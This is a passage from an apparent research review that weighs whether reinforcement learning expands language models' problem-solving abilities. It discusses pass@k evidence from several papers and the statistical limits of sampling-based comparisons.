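- In *h1* (2025), researchers chained GSM8K problems together and gradually lengthened the chains. On chains longer than any in training, the trained model stayed well ahead of the starting model even with 128 attempts. Training on ordinary GSM8K problems did not have this effect.
- *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the training objective. With 4,096 attempts per problem, the resulting model solved three AIME 2025 problems that neither the starting model nor a GRPO-trained model solved.
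- In *KARL* (2026), which trained agents that search for information, the trained model's best of two attempts outscored the starting model's best of 16.

The *KARL* result shows a large gain in efficiency, but 16 attempts are too few to establish that a problem was beyond the starting model. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts would fail all 16 attempts 85% of the time. Even with 4,096 attempts, a problem that the starting model solves once in 10,000 attempts would go unsolved 66% of the time, so a second test of the same model might solve it and appear to show a new ability.

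Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reserves "expansion" for problems that the starting model could not solve with any number of attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* notes that a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so no ability would ever count as new by that standard. It therefore compares models at a large but finite number of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise treats a model as lacking an ability if it fails after exhaustive sampling. It argues that training can create new abilities by making combinations of familiar steps reliable, and finds that performance on some problems gets worse while the average improves.

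The negative evidence does not cover the longest training recipes. Yue and colleagues did not settle whether a model given much more training could overtake the starting model. *What Broke & Why* did not test ProRL, a recipe with more steps, more varied tasks and periodic resets of the reference model. ProRL's developers report that their trained model solved problems that the starting model could not solve with extensive sampling.

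Even if those recipes succeed, they may not work with self-judgement, because a majority vote, unlike an answer key, seldom rewards a correct answer that the model rarely gives.
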